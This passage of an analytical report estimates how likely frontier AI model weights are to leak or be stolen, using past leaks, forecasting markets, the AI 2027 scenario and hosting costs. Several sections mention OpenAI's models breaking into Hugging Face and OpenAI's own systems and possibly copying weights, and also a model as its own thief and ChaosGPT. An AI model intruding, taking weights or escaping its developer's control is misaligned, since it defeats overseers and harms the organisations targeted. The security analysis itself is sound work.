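| Microsoft code, 2020 | Hackers linked to Russian intelligence | Espionage | Nothing |

In these cases, secrets became public through customers, licensees, amateur hackers and accidents, while known state spies did not publish what they took. The Shadow Brokers may be an exception. Many security researchers suspect that they worked for Russia. If so, a state published another state's secrets to embarrass it. A government that wanted to hurt an American AI company could do the same with the company's weights.

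### Turning the cases into a rate

The most relevant record for a release decision is that of companies that have tried to keep their frontier weights secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each done this for the four years since ChatGPT came out, a total of 12 company-years, and the weights of their closed models haven't become public.

Zero leaks in 12 company-years doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each company had a chance r of a leak each year, the chance of seeing none would be:

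(1 − r)<sup>12</sup>

This comes to 54 percent if r is 5 percent, 28 percent if r is 10 percent, and 5 percent if r is 22 percent. So the record fits a low rate best, but a rate of 10 percent would not be surprising, and only rates above about 20 percent look unlikely. A common way to get a single estimate from a count of zero is to add half an event:

0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.04, or about 4 percent a year

The same method gives very different results for other kinds of secret.

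| What counts | Leaks | Period | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 0 | 12 company-years | 4% |
| Any part of Microsoft's source code, however old | At least 4 | 33 years | 12% |
| The complete source code of the current version of Windows | 0 | 33 years | 1.5% |
| Source code of Claude Code | 2 | Just under 2 years | About one leak a year |

The Microsoft figures begin in 1993, when the company released the first version of Windows NT. Starting in 2004, the year of the first leak in the count, would raise the figure from 12 percent to about 17 percent. That would wrongly leave out the earlier years with no counted leaks, an easy mistake to make when building a list from famous cases.

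A similar rate can't be calculated for weights that a developer gives to selected outsiders, because nobody has published a list of such arrangements, and most attract no attention unless something goes wrong. Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models with researchers in the same way, and apparently no leak of those models drew much notice. LLaMA may have leaked because it was the first model Meta shared this way that many hobbyists wanted.

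For a closed frontier model held only by its developer and a few hosts, an analyst could therefore start with a q<sub>leak</sub> of about 4 percent over one year, or 8 percent over two. This overstates the risk to a particular model, since the company might leak a different one. But the public would also gain the capability if a rival's equivalent model leaked. If three companies each have a 4 percent chance of a leak within a year, the chance that at least one of them has a leak is about 12 percent.

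These figures are too low to support the claim that everyone will soon get a closed model through a leak, but high enough that a developer withholding a very dangerous model shouldn't rule one out. A company can adjust the 4 percent figure for how many employees, hosts and customers hold copies of its weights.

### What could make the rate wrong

The record of public leaks is nearly complete, but many private thefts never become public. Ladish notes that most targets on leaked NSA lists never appear in public reports of breaches. These missing thefts have little effect on an estimate of q<sub>leak</sub>, but they would badly distort an estimate of how often thieves publish what they steal.

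In four of the seven cases above, or about 57 percent, the thieves published what they had taken (the NovelAI and Twitch intruders, Lapsus$ and the Shadow Brokers). The other three were state operations that kept it. If the public hears of only one in ten thefts that stay private, those three represent 30, and the share of thieves who publish falls to 4 in 34, or about 12 percent. An analyst therefore shouldn't multiply the chance of a theft by 57 percent to estimate the chance of a leak.

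Source code also leaks much more easily than weights. At about 40 bytes a line, Claude Code's 500,000 lines take up about 20 MB, while Kimi K3's download is 1.56 TB, about 78,000 times as large. Programmers need to read source code, so thousands of laptops may hold copies, but few employees need to copy a model's weights. The higher rates for Microsoft and Claude Code are therefore a poor guide to how often weights will become public.

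LLaMA and Miqu were also small by current standards. LLaMA's largest version takes up 130 GB at two bytes per parameter, less than a tenth of K3's 1.56 TB. Size matters most while the thief is trying to get the file out. Once a model is public, even K3's size is no great obstacle, and people have already downloaded it.

Frontier weights are worth far more in 2026 than they were in 2022, so the next 12 company-years could be worse than the last 12. An estimate based on the count therefore needs a wide range.

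Finally, leaked code runs on almost any computer. Criminals needed no special hardware to run EternalBlue, and Vice reported that 4chan users were claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines within days of the leak. Few of them could run a model of K3's size that way. If one leaked, anyone could download it, but many people would have to wait for a smaller version or find someone willing to host the stolen model.

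## Reading forecasts of weight theft

Public leaks provide little evidence about thefts by spies, who keep what they steal to themselves. An analyst estimating q<sub>theft</sub> might therefore turn to published forecasts, which range from 7 to 65 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences between the questions, and very few people answered any of them.

### The published probabilities

The broadest question is from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* covers any theft or leak from any frontier lab before 1 January 2030. In December 2024, the median forecast from six forecasters was 65 percent. A leak like LLaMA's might count, so this isn't a forecast of theft alone.

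Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Its question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* resolves to yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. In May 2026, with about seven months left, 36 traders had set the price at 41 percent. None of the four companies appears to have made such a disclosure by early December, so the answer will probably be no.

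Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…* has stricter conditions. A government or another authoritative source must attribute the theft to sophisticated Russian hackers before 2030, and the stolen model must have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, over two and a half times as many as Llama 3.1. The market's probability was 50 percent in December 2025, but only three people had traded, and such markets usually start at 50 percent.

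The lowest forecast is about a theft that may already have happened. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* covers whether the models copied out any of OpenAI's weights. In September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation by the end of the year at 7 percent.

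Much larger surveys of AI experts exist, but none seems to be about weight theft. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, plus superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. The panel forecast major risks in May and June 2026, and the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The published highlights include no figure for stolen weights.

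### Converting to yearly rates

A forecast for five years and a forecast for seven months are hard to compare directly. If P is the chance that something happens at least once in T years, and the risk is the same every year, then:

yearly rate = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/T</sup>

For the 65 percent forecast, which had five years to run:

1 − 0.35<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.19, or 19 percent a year

| Question | Date of forecast | Deadline | Forecasters | Probability | Yearly rate |
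|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: theft or leak from any frontier lab | December 2024 | End of 2029 | 6 | 65% | 19% |
| Manifold: one of four companies announces a theft | May 2026 | End of 2026 | 36 | 41% | 60% |
| Manifold: public attribution of a theft to Russians | December 2025 | End of 2029 | 3 | 50% | 16% |
| Metaculus: confirmed loss of OpenAI weights in the July 2026 incident | September 2026 | End of 2026 | 14 | 7% | Not applicable, since it concerns one past event |

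These rates are hard to reconcile. A theft announced by one of the four companies would normally also count as a theft or leak from a frontier lab, so the announcement can't be more likely than the theft or leak. Yet its yearly rate is three times as high. Part of the gap could reflect a real change in risk, since the forecasts are 17 months apart and frontier weights became more valuable in between. The Russian market is also hard to reconcile with the 65 percent. Taken at face value, the two imply that most of the risk of any theft or leak comes from Russians who will be caught and named.

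More likely, a few small bets set these prices. On the announcement market, an automated trader's bet of 78 units of play money moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 percent. That trader estimated the chance at 18 percent. Another had estimated it at about 25 percent when the price was about 54 percent.

Converting a five-year forecast into a single yearly rate hides any change in risk over time. A 65 percent chance of a theft or leak over five years fits a steady risk of 19 percent a year, but it also fits yearly risks of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 32 percent. The chance of a theft or leak in the first two years is 34 percent in the steady case and under 15 percent in the rising one. For a model that will be out of date in two years, this difference matters more than the five-year total.

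### The AI 2027 security forecast

The most detailed forecast of weight theft is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about how superhuman AI might arrive. It follows a fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. A supplement by Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*, explains the assumptions about theft.

Dean splits RAND's security levels into weights security levels (WSL1 to WSL5), which concern the model file, and secrets security levels (SSL1 to SSL5), which concern know-how. RAND later covered know-how in a framework of its own. Dean also adds a 95 percent threshold that RAND's definitions lack. A company at WSL3 has a 95 percent chance of defeating an OC3 attacker who specifically tries to steal its frontier weights in under two months. At SSL3, it has the same chance of losing at most 1 KB of its 10 KB of most useful new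 information from the past month.

Because attackers can try again, a developer with a 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt still has about a 26 percent chance of losing the weights over six independent attempts in a year.

| Forecast level | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
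| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Dean starts OpenBrain at WSL2 because he assumes that about 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with the weights in late 2024, which made insiders hard to stop. He thinks Google might already have been at WSL3. He also suspects that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get some secrets. DeepCent starts at zero for weights because Chinese companies were publishing theirs.

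Several of Dean's numbers draw on anonymous polls of security professionals at two workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company before 2030". Four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78 percent who agreed is a share of respondents, not the probability of theft. If "most likely" means a chance above one half, agreeing implies only a rate of theft above about 13 percent a year.

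The other poll, in January 2025, asked ten participants for probabilities. They gave a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would learn within a month of a theft in 2027, and a 41.5 percent chance that a computing cluster the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted both upward because AI advances quickly in the scenario and the government gets more involved. In the story, the government finds out within a month and OpenBrain reaches WSL5 by December 2027, although the participants had thought each outcome slightly less likely than not.

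### The theft in the story

In AI 2027's scenario, China steals Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on better algorithms, in February 2027. OpenBrain is at security level 3 (SL3), which RAND never expected to stop a state. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to get into the servers. They defeat the chips' confidential computing by extracting encryption keys through a side channel, which is information that hardware unintentionally leaks as it works.

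The thieves copy the file in pieces from about 25 servers, finishing in under two hours. Each server sends roughly 100 GB at under 1 GB per second. The data centre's connections can carry about 100 GB per second, so the traffic doesn't stand out much. An AI monitor detects an odd transfer, but too late. Under the cap of 10 MB per second considered earlier, copying a 3 TB file would have taken about three and a half days, so this theft depends on OpenBrain having no such cap.

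Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails, because it started late and infiltrated the wrong places. Its failure is a reason not to treat all states as one group with a single q<sub>theft</sub>. The US then tightens OpenBrain's security, and China doesn't steal the next two models. The authors considered whether China would steal them a toss-up when they wrote the story, so this outcome isn't good evidence that thieves will steal a company's models only once.

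The story also doesn't include a probability for the theft it describes. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the team tried to get the most important points right, then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. China is far more likely to steal a model at some point than to steal the second model in a series in February 2027 by the method in the story.

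The authors have since revised their dates more than once. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the theft comes 22 months after publication, so at that pace it would happen in about February 2028.

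Their estimates then shifted back toward earlier dates. By April 2026, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November 2026, AI Futures Project headed its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

All of these revisions concern the speed of AI progress. The security supplement still has its April 2025 numbers, including the polls. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 because of what the model can do, so faster progress would give it a reason to steal the model sooner. But faster progress wouldn't be evidence that the theft was more likely to succeed.

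### Thefts that happen, come to light and reach the public

The forecasts also differ in what has to become known. A theft can happen without anyone noticing, and a company or government that notices may keep quiet. So:

P(announced) = P(happens) × P(detected, if it happens) × P(announced, if detected)

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a state steals some company's weights before a deadline. Suppose also that the victim has a 50 percent chance of detecting the theft by then and, having done so, a 30 percent chance of announcing it in time. The chance of an announced theft is:

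0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 percent

One forecaster could say 40 percent and another 6 percent even if they agreed about everything. The inputs are invented, but the chance of detection is close to what the ten workshop participants expected.

Delays widen the gap when a deadline is near. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum more than a year after it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were behind the break-in (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). Researchers later pointed to warning signs from two months before the attack (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July*).

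The formula can also be reversed, by dividing a forecast by the chance of confirmation to get the chance of a loss. The 7 percent forecast about OpenAI's weights required confirmation within about four months. If a real loss had a one in three chance of being confirmed by then, the forecast would imply a 21 percent chance that a loss had happened.

The same step makes the 41 percent market look too high. The market counts any theft since it opened, about two and a half years earlier, so an old theft that came to light in 2026 would count. Even so, if each theft had a one in three chance of becoming public before 2027, a 41 percent chance of at least one announcement would require an average of about 1.6 thefts from the four companies, including those still secret and those yet to happen. A trader who doubts there would be that many has to either bet against the market or believe that companies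 find and disclose thefts quickly. For the Russian market, somebody must also identify the thief.

### From some theft to a particular model

A developer making a release decision needs to know the chance that a particular group will get a particular model by a particular date. The headline forecasts mostly cover theft by anyone, from any company, over several years, and including more possible thieves and companies raises the probability.

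Take the 19 percent yearly rate and suppose that five companies face equal and independent risks. The rate for each is:

1 − 0.81<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.04, or about 4 percent a year

Over two years, that is about 8 percent. That figure still covers leaks as well as thefts, and any model the company owns, including old ones. The chance that an ordinary criminal group ends up with the newest model is even lower.

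The thefts may not be independent, though. If a single state campaign would steal from all five companies or none, each company's risk is the full 19 percent. Thieves also prefer the best model, so the leading company probably faces more than an equal share of the risk. A developer could use the same forecast to defend any figure from 4 to 19 percent, or a higher one if it is the obvious target.

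I am wary of using such thin forecasts to choose within that range. The median of six people's forecasts can move a long way when one of them changes their mind. People who attend AI security workshops are also more likely than most to worry about theft. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar tilt in a different survey, whose respondents were mostly junior and tended to see a high risk of AI catastrophe. The forecasts also aren't independent. One of the automated traders on Manifold justified a bet against a theft in 2026 partly by citing AI 2027, which puts it in 2027.

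The workshop poll is the most useful of these forecasts for the dispute about release. It modestly supports Zuckerberg's premise that capable states can and will steal a frontier model, because most of the security professionals who answered expected at least one such theft by 2030. It does not support the claim that everyone else will get the model too. For any one model, the company's defences and the record of past leaks are a better basis for an estimate, and a forecast is mainly a reason to recheck that estimate if the two are very different.

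Better questions would make forecasts of weight theft more useful. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated…* at least distinguishes the theft of a frontier model from the theft of a small one. It sets a minimum amount of training computation, which rises a hundredfold between its 2026 and 2028 deadlines.

Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) concerned a single model, OPT-175B, which Meta was sharing with selected researchers. The question ran from May 2022 to the end of that year and drew 57 forecasters, more than any of the questions above. Their forecast stood at 1 percent when it closed, and the model hadn't leaked. A closing forecast is bound to be low when almost no time remains, so the 1 percent is weak evidence of forecasting skill. It would also have been a very poor guide to LLaMA,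 which leaked after Meta shared it in much the same way two months after the question closed.

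## Following a stolen model to its users

A developer that expects its model to be stolen still has to work out who could then use it. That depends on whether the thief keeps the weights, sells copies or posts them online, which depends largely on what the thief wanted the model for.

### What different thieves want

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay that Banerjee says he wrote hastily, lists motives for theft and argues against two obvious ones. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to the public, since a state like Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If OpenAI hadn't yet released the stolen model, it could do so and undercut the thief. He also expects the weights to reveal the model's architecture but little else about the developer's research, unless the model was trained on the company's internal documents, which a thief might get it to repeat.

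A leading state would gain most from a model that its owner still uses only internally. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times as fast, and thinks stealing it would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. At that speed, a year's research would take about ten weeks, although the thief would have to supply the chips for experiments. A state with this motive would want to keep the model to itself, because any rival with a copy would speed up too.

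A state with few chips and no frontier lab has less use for an automated researcher. It might want the model for surveillance, hacking or weapons work, which could need much less computing power. It could also trade a copy to a richer ally. Banerjee thinks some states might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but he expects only those racing to build advanced AI to be interested. He also doubts that the weights would be worth much if open models were only a couple of months behind. A state that can't exploit a lead also loses less by publishing the model to hurt the country that built it.

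Weaker attackers usually want money or amusement, according to RAND's Sella Nevo in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A criminal group could demand a ransom, as Lapsus$ did with Nvidia. But a victim that pays can't check that the group has deleted its copy. If the victim refuses to pay, the group has a reason to publish the model so that its next victim takes the threat seriously. A ransom attempt is therefore one of the likelier ways for a theft to become a release.

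Criminals might also sell access to the stolen model. Banerjee's argument about prices applies only to customers who could use the original instead. People whom the original would refuse, such as someone who wants help with ransomware, might pay well above OpenAI's price for a copy without safeguards. The customers wouldn't hold the weights, so the police could end their access by seizing the servers, if they found them before anyone made another copy.

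What an insider does with stolen weights depends on who else is involved. Nevo mentions bribery, extortion and ideology as reasons an employee might steal them. An employee who is bribed or extorted gives the weights to whoever bribed or threatened them, often a state or a criminal group. A disaffected employee acting alone would have to find a buyer, which is risky, or post the weights online.

Activists who believe that AI should be open would publish a model they stole. Activists who want to slow AI development might do the same, since a leak would cut into the profits that pay for the next model. Banerjee considers theft by activists very unlikely, and says he isn't concerned about weaker attackers because states would be worse and scarier. He may be right about the total danger, but activists matter more to a release decision than you would expect from their small numbers, because they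 are the thieves most likely to give the model to everyone.

### Why a thief would keep quiet

Besides protecting its advantage, a state has reason for secrecy because it will probably want the next model too, and the victim will tighten security once it learns of the first theft. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance, but adds that they could well get many because security is hard.

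He also thinks a state would suffer diplomatically if the world learned it had stolen an American frontier model. Nevo is less sure that exposure deters states in general. He says that Russian and Chinese groups that steal commercial secrets or attack power grids care about achieving their goal, and that for their governments "it's not that terrible if they get caught." Stealing a frontier model with military uses might provoke a stronger reaction than stealing the usual commercial secret, but nobody has tested this.

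Developers can also make their models traceable if stolen. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The developer could then type the passphrase into a suspicious online service to check whether it was running the developer's model. Brown and colleagues propose forensic watermarks for tracing stolen weights. These measures discourage a thief from publishing the model or selling access to it. They do much less against a thief who runs it on an isolated network, where the developer can't send it a question or inspect the file. Even when they identify the model, they may not identify the thief unless the developer marks each copy differently.

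### How the secret could get out anyway

A thief who sells a copy of a model still has the model. This makes resale tempting, but it also lowers the price, since a buyer who pays for exclusive use can't tell whether the thief is still using the model or selling it to others. Each buyer can also resell it.

Nuclear technology provides a precedent for private resale. Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, although the designs didn't become available to everyone.

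The thief also has to protect its copy from other thieves. Nevo calls the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure", and a state that runs a stolen model needs much the same equipment as the company it robbed. He also notes that while Russian hackers were exploiting SolarWinds, China was separately using a flaw in SolarWinds software to get into US government agencies. If one state can reach a model, others may be able to reach the original or the stolen copy, whichever is less protected.

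Then there are the thief's own staff. Nevo argues that the head of an AI company could not name 50 employees whom he was at least 98 percent confident wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that none of them would is:

0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent

The same arithmetic applies to an intelligence agency, which can vet its staff more thoroughly and threaten them with prison. Each of the 50 might therefore be 99.9 percent likely not to take a copy, which would lower the chance that at least one does from 64 percent to about 5 percent. But if the agency gives the model to researchers at a commercial lab, the risk also depends on the lab's staff and security.

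Finally, a government that has stolen a model may publish it to embarrass the company it was stolen from, as Russia may have done to the NSA by publishing its hacking tools through the Shadow Brokers. This becomes more attractive as the model ages, because an old model gives its holder less of an advantage but publishing it would still humiliate the company.

### What it takes to run the model

The 1.4 TB estimated earlier for Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 18 accelerators (chips built for AI) with 80 GB of memory each. The actual download is 1.56 TB, which needs at least 20. Running the model would take three servers of eight chips each, because 20 chips would have almost no memory left for it to work in.

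With newer chips, one server of eight Nvidia B300s is enough, or 16 of the slightly older B200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists B300s at $9.50 per chip-hour:

8 chips × $9.50 = $76 an hour, or about $670,000 a year

Rental prices vary, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, or about $87 an hour for eight. It put the older 80 GB H100 at $2.95 an hour, so three servers with eight H100s each would cost about $71 an hour and be much harder to use well.

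RAND's budgets for each grade of attacker cover only the theft, not running the model afterwards, but they give some idea of what different thieves could afford.

| Grade | Budget for one operation | What it would rent at $76 an hour per server |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | One server for 13 hours |
| OC2 | $10,000 | One server for five and a half days |
| OC3 | $1 million | One server for 18 months |
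| OC4 | $10 million | 15 servers for a year |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 1,500 servers for a year |

So the cost of hardware doesn't prevent groups other than states from running a stolen model. A crime syndicate could rent a server for as long as the model stayed useful, and even a hobbyist could afford to rent one for an evening. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, and it would need the same kind of server as anyone else.

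Renting servers carries a risk of discovery. The thief has to put the weights on a cloud company's machines, under an account that somebody pays for, and investigators can ask the company who is paying. A careful criminal might use a stolen account, but could lose the server if the account's owner noticed the bill.

### How many people one copy can serve

According to vLLM, one person using K3 on eight chips gets about 111 tokens per second, or 331 with a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for K3 to check. Sharing the chips serves many more people but slows each person's answers. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, ran 32 requests at once on 16 B200s and got about nine tokens per second for each, or around seven words per second, which is faster than most people read. At Nebius' price of $8.50 an hour per B200, the 16 chips cost $136 an hour, or $4.25 per simultaneous user.

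Engineers have since tested Moonshot AI's K3 on 16 chips of a similar type with up to 56 sessions at once, according to a deployment guide for the model. More people than that could share such a system, because most of them wouldn't be waiting for an answer at any given moment. If each person had a request running 5 percent of the time, a system handling 32 requests at once would serve about 640 people.

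Long tasks reduce these numbers. AMD's (2026) figures for a server with eight MI355X chips imply that the memory left after loading K3 can hold at most seven conversations of a million tokens each. A gang that wanted the model to work through huge amounts of stolen code could therefore run far fewer sessions at once on each server than one that wanted short, persuasive emails.

A state that wants to use the model on a larger scale runs into a shortage of chips. Serving 10,000 officials at once would take about 5,000 B200s at Lambda's rate, though better software would reduce that number. Automating a large research programme could take many more. Older chips are a poor substitute. At one fast setting, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows a B300 processing about 30 times as many tokens per second as an H200.

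China has large AI companies and its own chip makers, but the United States restricts its access to the best chips. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened its export controls. These controls slow China's training and would also limit how much it could do with stolen weights. A stolen model would compete with China's own models for scarce chips, so it would have to be clearly better to be worth running on a large scale.

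### What the thief has to do without

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. If the developer later improves it or fixes a flaw, the thief has to steal the new version or do the work independently. The thief may also lack the training code, which the developer may have stored separately from the weights.

The release of Moonshot AI's K3 shows how much help an open model's users get. Moonshot shared the architecture with vLLM's developers in advance, and Nvidia and AMD wrote software to make the model run well on their chips. Moonshot also published a fast program for one of K3's unusual components. An independent programmer improved it, and vLLM's team checked the improvements within a day and built them into its own version. K3's deployment guide links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips and warns that two mismatched settings on AMD chips can corrupt the output without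 producing an error.

A thief who asked for this kind of help would risk revealing what the model was. A leading state can assign a few hundred engineers to the problem instead. Doing without the help would be much harder for a criminal group, although criminals could now get a lot of help from other AI models. They also only need the model to work well enough for a few dozen people, even if it runs inefficiently.

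### When a theft stays contained

The claim that theft confines a model to a few capable states is plausible under these conditions:

- The company's security stops everyone except states.
- The thief values exclusive use more than money or publicity.
- Few people hold copies, and they guard them well.
- The model goes out of date before a copy escapes.

The third condition is the easiest to underestimate. Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance per year of letting the weights become public, independently of the others. The chance that k holders keep them private for t years is:

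0.95<sup>k × t</sup>

If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking the secret each year, one holder has a 90 percent chance of keeping it for two years, and five holders have a 60 percent chance of all keeping it. The 5 percent is invented, but the example shows why a state that shares a model with allies or sells it to them is much less likely to contain it.

A theft comes close to a public release if the thief posts the file, or sells it so widely that nearly anyone who wants it can find a seller. The thief also has to do this before free models overtake the stolen one.

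An unlikely theft by an activist can add nearly as much to q<sub>leak</sub> as a much likelier theft by a state. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a state steals a model within two years, and a 10 percent chance that such a theft makes the weights public in that time. State theft then adds three percentage points to the chance of a leak. If criminals and activists have only a 5 percent chance of stealing the model but would publish it half the time, they add another 2.5 points. These inputs are also invented, but a company that makes theft by weaker attackers very unlikely may prevent nearly half of the leaks that theft would have caused, even if it does nothing to stop states.

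Even if a stolen model is published, it benefits different people than an official release would. Several companies began selling access to K3 within hours of its release, but most would be reluctant to host a model whose owner could sue them. A hospital without its own AI servers would then probably be unable to use the stolen model. A criminal could still rent a server and run the stolen file. The theft could therefore bring most of the misuse that people fear from open release and fewer of the benefits, which also depend on how freely other developers can build on the model.

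### When one holder is worse than many

Counting the holders of a stolen model is a poor way to measure the harm from the theft, because holders differ in what they can do with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A terrorist cell with a stolen model might still lack a laboratory and anyone who knows how to work in one. A leading state has all six attributes and could use the model to speed up its existing programmes.

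This also applies to less powerful states. Zhang notes that in February 2026, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Gekker and colleagues add that theft by a rival state could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race between countries. Nevo worries most about someone using a model to do something terrible, and points out that a dangerous model stays dangerous after its developer has released a better one. He gives the example of ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity, which someone built with GPT-4 less than a month after that model's launch. The agent didn't get far, but it shows how quickly a widely available model reaches someone who will try to use it for catastrophic harm.

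The danger from states strengthens the case for better security but not, by itself, the case for publishing the weights. Publishing leaves the state with its copy and gives one to everybody else. If the state accounts for 90 percent of the harm that a model could do in the wrong hands, withholding the weights from others after a theft still prevents the remaining 10 percent. Whether withholding them is worthwhile depends on how much good those others would have done with the model.

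Publishing the weights could reduce the total harm if it helped defenders enough to offset what the state and other attackers could do. But defenders may not need the weights, since a developer can give them access to the model instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. However, the developer then decides who gets access and what the model will refuse to do, which was the problem Hugging Face's investigators ran into with Claude.

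## Measuring what public release adds

A thief who keeps a stolen model private has to get it running, pay for the chips and fix whatever goes wrong. When a developer publishes a model, thousands of other people do that work and share the results. Publication therefore gives more people the model and also makes it cheaper to run, easier to use and sometimes more capable, for researchers and criminals alike. The formula for added access omits these improvements because it covers only whether a group gets a capability at all.

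### GLM-5.2's first month

Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites a ranking that placed it first among open models and third among all available ones. The model has 753 billion parameters, so the weights take up about 1.5 TB at two bytes per parameter.

Customers could use the model the same day without downloading anything, because the hosting company Featherless had arranged in advance to serve it. By 17 June, Unsloth, which makes compressed and easily retrained versions of other developers' models, had posted a second copy on Hugging Face. The page for that copy, Unsloth's *GLM-5.2*, included ready-made commands for running the model and links to instructions for five free serving programs. On 30 June, NVIDIA (2026) released a version packaged for its own chips.

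By 16 July, Z.ai's own page showed 513,000 downloads and 4,013 likes, the most likes among the 15 new models in *Four weeks of open weights* (2026). That week, Hugging Face announced that it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models.

Compression makes it feasible for smaller organisations to run a model like this. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB. One reader of Hugging Face's announcement commented that it runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers, which have 128 GB of memory each. Smaller models can shrink much further. On 4 July, the company Prism ML released a 27-billion-parameter model that fits in 3.9 GB, runs on a laptop and keeps about 90 percent of its benchmark scores.

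A thief can compress a stolen model too, but has to do it alone or use general-purpose tools that nobody has tested on that model. Having to spend a week on trial and error, instead of running a single command, could stop a small criminal group from using the model at all.

### Cheap hosting and the right to build

Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50 for the same number, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), although GLM-5.2 beat it on one web design test. Anyone can host an open model, so Z.ai can't raise its price far without losing customers to other hosts.

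A thief working alone would pay much more. The server priced earlier for Kimi K3 costs $76 an hour and gives a single user about 111 tokens per second, or 400,000 an hour. That comes to about $190 per million tokens, more than 40 times Z.ai's price. The comparison is rough because K3 is the larger model, but most of the gap exists because a commercial host spreads the cost of each server over many customers.

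Cheap hosting probably helps ordinary users more than it helps criminals. A host can log requests and close accounts, so someone planning a serious crime may prefer a private server even at 40 times the price. Compressed versions help both groups because anyone can run them privately.

The licence matters mainly to people who obey the law. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company can therefore build a product on it without fear that Z.ai will sue. Companies routinely build on open models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters start from Chinese models.

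Much of the value of open models goes to users rather than developers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that put open models at 20 percent of usage by tokens but only 4 percent of revenue. If closed models account for the rest, open models earn about a sixth as much per token as closed ones.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

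Hugging Face counts both downloads and derivative models, which are versions of a published model that others have retrained, compressed or merged. It published figures for the leading model families in August 2026.

| Developer | Downloads, January to July 2026 | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | About 58,000 |

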